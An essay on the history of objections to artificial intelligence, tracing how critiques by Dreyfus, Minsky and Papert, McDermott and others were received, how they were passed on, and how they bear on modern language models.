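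Both sides could write down their standards beforehand, as McCarthy and Levy did for their chess bet, which worked because they had agreed on the terms. A bet on general intelligence is harder to specify. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing long programs without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

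A proof checker can settle the last of these. Others, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, depend almost as much on the judges' opinions as Simon's prediction about music did. The two sides could reduce that dependence by having the judges compare unlabelled work by people and machines, as Carroll's raters did. They could also agree on unpublished questions and state in advance which other tasks a successful machine should be able to do. Critics would then have good grounds for a new test if a machine passed the first one but failed those tasks, and would have to explain what was still missing if it could do them too.

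## How the objections were received and passed on

Some recent critics of AI read the early objections or heard them from the people who first made them. Others reached the same objections after watching a program fail. Two critics who reach an objection from different failures give it some independent support, which ten critics who all took it from Dreyfus do not.

### RAND, MIT and the lunch table

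In the early 1960s, Dreyfus's students at MIT told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge he was teaching obsolete. His brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND, which hired Dreyfus through him to assess its AI research. Paul Armer, who arranged this, had expected Dreyfus to be impartial, but his paper compared the field to alchemy. Newell and Simon objected strongly. Armer delayed publishing the paper, then decided that disliking its conclusion "was no reason not to publish it". Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, says Dreyfus wrote it in 1964, which would make the delay about a year. By other accounts, he wrote it in the summer of 1965, a few months before it came out in December.

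Simon said he resented "the RAND name attached to that garbage". At MIT, Dreyfus recalled, colleagues who worked on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Weizenbaum disagreed with much of what Dreyfus wrote but made a point of eating with him in public, because he thought the others' behaviour was "not the way to treat a human being".

Papert's 1968 memo explains some of the anger. Dreyfus's conclusions bothered Papert less than the way readers judged the papers. He wrote that a taxi driver or his "maiden Aunt Agatha" believed the same things just as firmly, but that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions and did not care whether the reasoning was any good. When he pointed out errors, they told him the errors didn't matter. They said the muddle about chess, for example, was beside the point because machine translation really had run into trouble. Papert's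 complaint was fair, but it applied equally to anyone who dismissed the papers because they disliked the conclusions.

Newell later conceded that AI researchers had never answered Dreyfus's main objection, that nobody can break the context of human action into separate elements. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) quotes a 1983 passage in which he wrote that the replies "have simply not engaged this issue". Papert had come closest with his pair of simultaneous equations. But these start with two well-defined unknowns, x and y, and Dreyfus denied that everyday situations come already divided into well-defined parts.

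### Insiders and outsiders

Critics who worked in the field usually got more technical answers than outsiders did. When Bar-Hillel presented his "box in the pen" example, his colleagues proposed giving the machine more knowledge. McDermott published his complaints in the field's newsletter. But Weizenbaum was an insider too, and McCarthy called his book incoherent. Lighthill was an outsider and got detailed replies, no doubt partly because his report could affect the funding of the people replying.

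An insider's objections could also be dismissed. David Parnas, a software engineer, had learned about AI from some of its founders at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM, he recalls examining a 1967 doctoral thesis about a program that supposedly understood drawings and typed questions about them. He asked to try the program and repeatedly made it fail. Simon, who had supervised the work, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users".

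Tone also affected how objections were received. After the chess game at MIT, Simon told Dreyfus that people "bitten by your sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back. But it probably mattered more whether a critic had named something a program would have to do. Papert could test Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess by arranging a game, but researchers could easily ignore Dreyfus's claim about context because it did not say which task would defeat a program.

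### A theorem remembered as stronger than it was

Minsky and Papert were insiders who stated their objection precisely, but readers took it to prove far more than it did. Their theorems did not cover networks with several adjustable layers, yet many researchers came to believe that the book had shown neural networks to be useless. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) investigated how this happened by interviewing people who had built or funded the early networks.

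Some people objected at the time. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block complained in a 1970 review that what perceptron researchers took for "a temporary handhold, Minsky and Papert interpret as the final structure". Bernard Widrow of Stanford told Olazaran that the limits were irrelevant to the more sophisticated networks his group had studied. But few people were left to argue, since Widrow's group had moved on to other work and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had stopped when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak, but he died in a boating accident in 1971.

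Funding had gone elsewhere before the book appeared. Rosenblatt's main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. Yet in a 1988 study, the defence agency, by then called DARPA, wrote that Minsky and Papert had pointed out the exclusive-or problem, "whereupon" the agency largely abandoned neural networks. This account treats the theorem as the cause of a decision the agency had mostly made already.

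In 1976 Newell and Simon supported their view of intelligence as symbol processing partly by citing "the absence of specific competing hypotheses". That absence was partly a result of the earlier verdict, which had left hardly anyone willing to fund research on the main competitor.

Minsky and Papert described the effect of *Perceptrons* differently as neural networks went out of fashion and came back. In 1981 Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". By 1988 neural networks were popular again, and Papert complained that AI researchers had treated the book as "a proof that neural nets were universally bad", although more than half of it covered what perceptrons could do. In *One AI or Many?*, he mocked the standard history by retelling it as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial. Minsky told a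 conference that year, "I was wrong about Dreyfus too, but I haven't admitted it yet." The audience applauded, but he spent the rest of the talk criticising neural networks much as before.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the exaggerated version took hold because symbolic AI was becoming an established field and needed to justify its position. This is a persuasive account of how people read the theorems. The earlier thesis goes further, arguing that one side's technical superiority is always a result of winning a scientific controversy, never the cause. That gives too little weight to the technical problems of 1969, when nobody had a good way to train several layers and computers were small. Even Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless at the time. These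 were good reasons to doubt that neural networks would succeed soon, but they did not prove that networks never would.

### Winograd and Agre

Dreyfus changed the work of at least two AI researchers who had trained at MIT, including Terry Winograd, who had written SHRDLU. In 1976 Winograd was looking for the "atoms" and "particles" of knowledge, by analogy with physics. By 1984 he was writing about how hard it is to formalise the common-sense background people use to judge which goals and strategies are relevant. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that he had "lost faith" in AI and was teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford.

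In 1986 Winograd published *Understanding Computers and Cognition* with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean cabinet minister who had studied with Dreyfus at Berkeley. According to Brey, they wanted designers to fit computers into the human world where people use them, rather than impose the computer's logic on it. Winograd probably had doubts of his own by then, since he knew firsthand how hard it was to extend SHRDLU. Dreyfus and Heidegger offered him an explanation for that difficulty.

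Philip Agre went on building programs, but of a different kind. In the late 1980s he and David Chapman wrote Pengi, which played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. A conventional program would have stored a symbol and a location for every bee and planned a series of moves. Pengi kept track of things only by their role in its current activity, such as "the bee I am chasing", and chose each move from what was on the screen at that moment. Brey describes this work as explicitly inspired by Dreyfus, and it became known as "Heideggerian AI". Agre and Chapman did it at MIT, where their predecessors had avoided Dreyfus at lunch. Dreyfus was not satisfied, and in 2007 he published "Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian".

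Dreyfus's influence is easy to overstate. Brey also credits him with much of the inspiration for work like that of Rodney Brooks, who gave an MIT robot called Cog a body so that it could learn by interacting with people and things. But Brooks had written in 1991 that his approach resembled work inspired by Heidegger but came purely from engineering. If so, his work supports Dreyfus more strongly than a follower's would, because he reached similar ideas independently.

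### From McDermott and Dreyfus to Mitchell and after

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* collected several early objections in 2021, a time of great optimism about AI. Mitchell lists four mistaken assumptions:

- Progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell takes this criticism from Dreyfus and, through him, from Bar-Hillel.
- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines. Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec had both pointed out that it is often the other way round.
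- A program or a test involves the ability it is named after. This is McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, and the body hardly matters.

The arguments changed a little as they were repeated. Dreyfus's 1965 paper used the comparison of a man climbing a tree. In the later version that Mitchell quotes, the climber is a monkey, and Dreyfus credits the comparison to his brother. Mitchell credits Bar-Hillel with the term "first-step fallacy", but Bar-Hillel's 1960 paper used another name and made a narrower point about effort.

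Mitchell also extended McDermott's complaint to the names of benchmarks. After programs outscored people on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. A blog post, *wishful mnemonics* (2023), then quoted McDermott "as quoted by Mitchell". The quoted passage includes his advice about names but leaves out his complaint about programs that nobody finished.

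Some of Mitchell's examples have aged badly. Mitchell counted calling the language model GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence" as a false step, but later models built in much the same way now do a very wide range of work. The point about easy and hard things has held up better, but it also counts against sceptics. Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, so human difficulty is a poor reason to think that machines will fail at a task, as AI's recent proofs show.

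Kambhampati's group cited McDermott in 2025 when it objected to calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a later paper by Mitchell and David Krakauer for its account of understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, but argues that many strong objections to human-like language about AI are misguided. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) cites Dreyfus on why fixed rules fail when context constantly shifts. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites him on skill, and notes that language models have reopened the question of whether machines can have tacit knowledge.

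Parnas's 2017 column makes similar objections without mentioning McDermott or Dreyfus. He writes that "use of anthropomorphic terms obscures the actual mechanism", which is McDermott's point. He also recalls that his teachers designed programs to read letters by asking people how they told an 8 from a B. The rules people gave always failed when programmed, because people "could do the job but could not explain how". Dreyfus could have used this example. Parnas had seen these failures himself, so he may well have reached the objection independently, though he was looking at the same generation of programs as the earlier critics.

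### When nobody writes the rules

Parnas used character recognition as an example to argue against imitating people, and wrote that computers still could not read characters reliably. But neural networks had been reading handwritten cheques since the 1990s. They learned from labelled examples, so nobody had to explain how people read. Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI had depended on the inference that no program can have knowledge that nobody can write down. That inference fails for a trained network, even if the knowledge is as hard to write down as he thought.

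In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers made a different argument about networks. To be useful, a network has to treat new cases as being of the same type as the ones it has learned, but examples alone do not settle what counts as the same type. Someone shown the sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, by doubling, or with 7, by adding one more each time. People largely share a sense of which answer is reasonable in a given situation. A designer can restrict how a network generalises, but it will then generalise sensibly only in the ways the designer foresaw. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that a network without such help might need a brain, body, needs and emotions like ours to generalise as we do. They said that the approach might be "getting a deserved chance to fail", but not that it was bound to fail.

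Language models avoid much of this problem. They learn much of people's sense of what is reasonable from an enormous amount of human writing, without having a body and without a designer spelling it out. They can still generalise wrongly, but researchers can test for that, as they did with the network that gave taxi directions in Manhattan.

Arguments about tacit knowledge have changed in the same way, shifting from what programmers cannot write down to what the training data lack or what a model cannot learn from them. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) says that models learn from "digital shadows" of reality, and illustrates this with a puzzle about an object and its shadows. One answer was a kind of paper cup that folds flat and is sometimes found at water fountains. Someone who had never seen one would be unlikely to think of it.

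*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) suggests leaving a task to people when no learning method can recover the tacit knowledge it requires. It takes an example from Collins and Kusch, who argued in 1998 that nobody can write a fixed rule for a genuine love letter, because the social group keeps changing what counts as one. A model trained on recent writing might keep up with these changes fairly well, but even a well-written love letter may not be genuine if a machine wrote it.

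*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) uses Dreyfus's argument to explain why language models work. In a skill such as cycling, speed, lean and steering all affect one another continuously, so nobody can state the skill as separate rules. The paper argues that language models are most valuable for abilities of this kind. It goes too far in calling such knowledge impossible in principle to write down, since physicists write equations for planets that continuously affect one another. People cannot, however, write such knowledge as a set of rules that each make sense on their own.

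### The revival of the Dreyfus story

In 2026 the story of how MIT treated Dreyfus was circulating again on social media, in faculty meetings and in newsletters sceptical of educational technology. Stager and Martinez summarise its moral: he saw the truth sixty years ago, spoke out "and was punished for his prophecy". They reply that the story is separate from the argument, and that people are again praising a conclusion without checking the reasoning. Computers have since done several things Dreyfus said they could not do. Stager and Martinez add that any force his criticism had was against symbolic AI, so it is "disingenuous" to use it to reject today's generative AI (programs that produce text or images).

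They are right that his colleagues' rudeness is no evidence for his views. But it is unfair to call anyone who relies on the 1988 argument "disingenuous", because that argument was about neural networks, even if current models have answered much of it. They also say mistakes like his encouraged people to give up on solvable problems, but they don't name anyone who did.

Dreyfus's admirers have had some reason to call him vindicated. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, even likens one of the 1965 paper's machines, an analogue device made of resistors, to modern machine learning. In 2001 Brey judged that events had proved Dreyfus right in many respects, partly because no program could yet answer open-ended questions about a text or interpret images. Programs now do both, so that evidence is out of date. Dreyfus himself said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." He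 was largely right about symbolic AI, since hand-written rules had not produced general intelligence. But within a few years, neural networks running on digital computers began a series of successes that led to today's language models.
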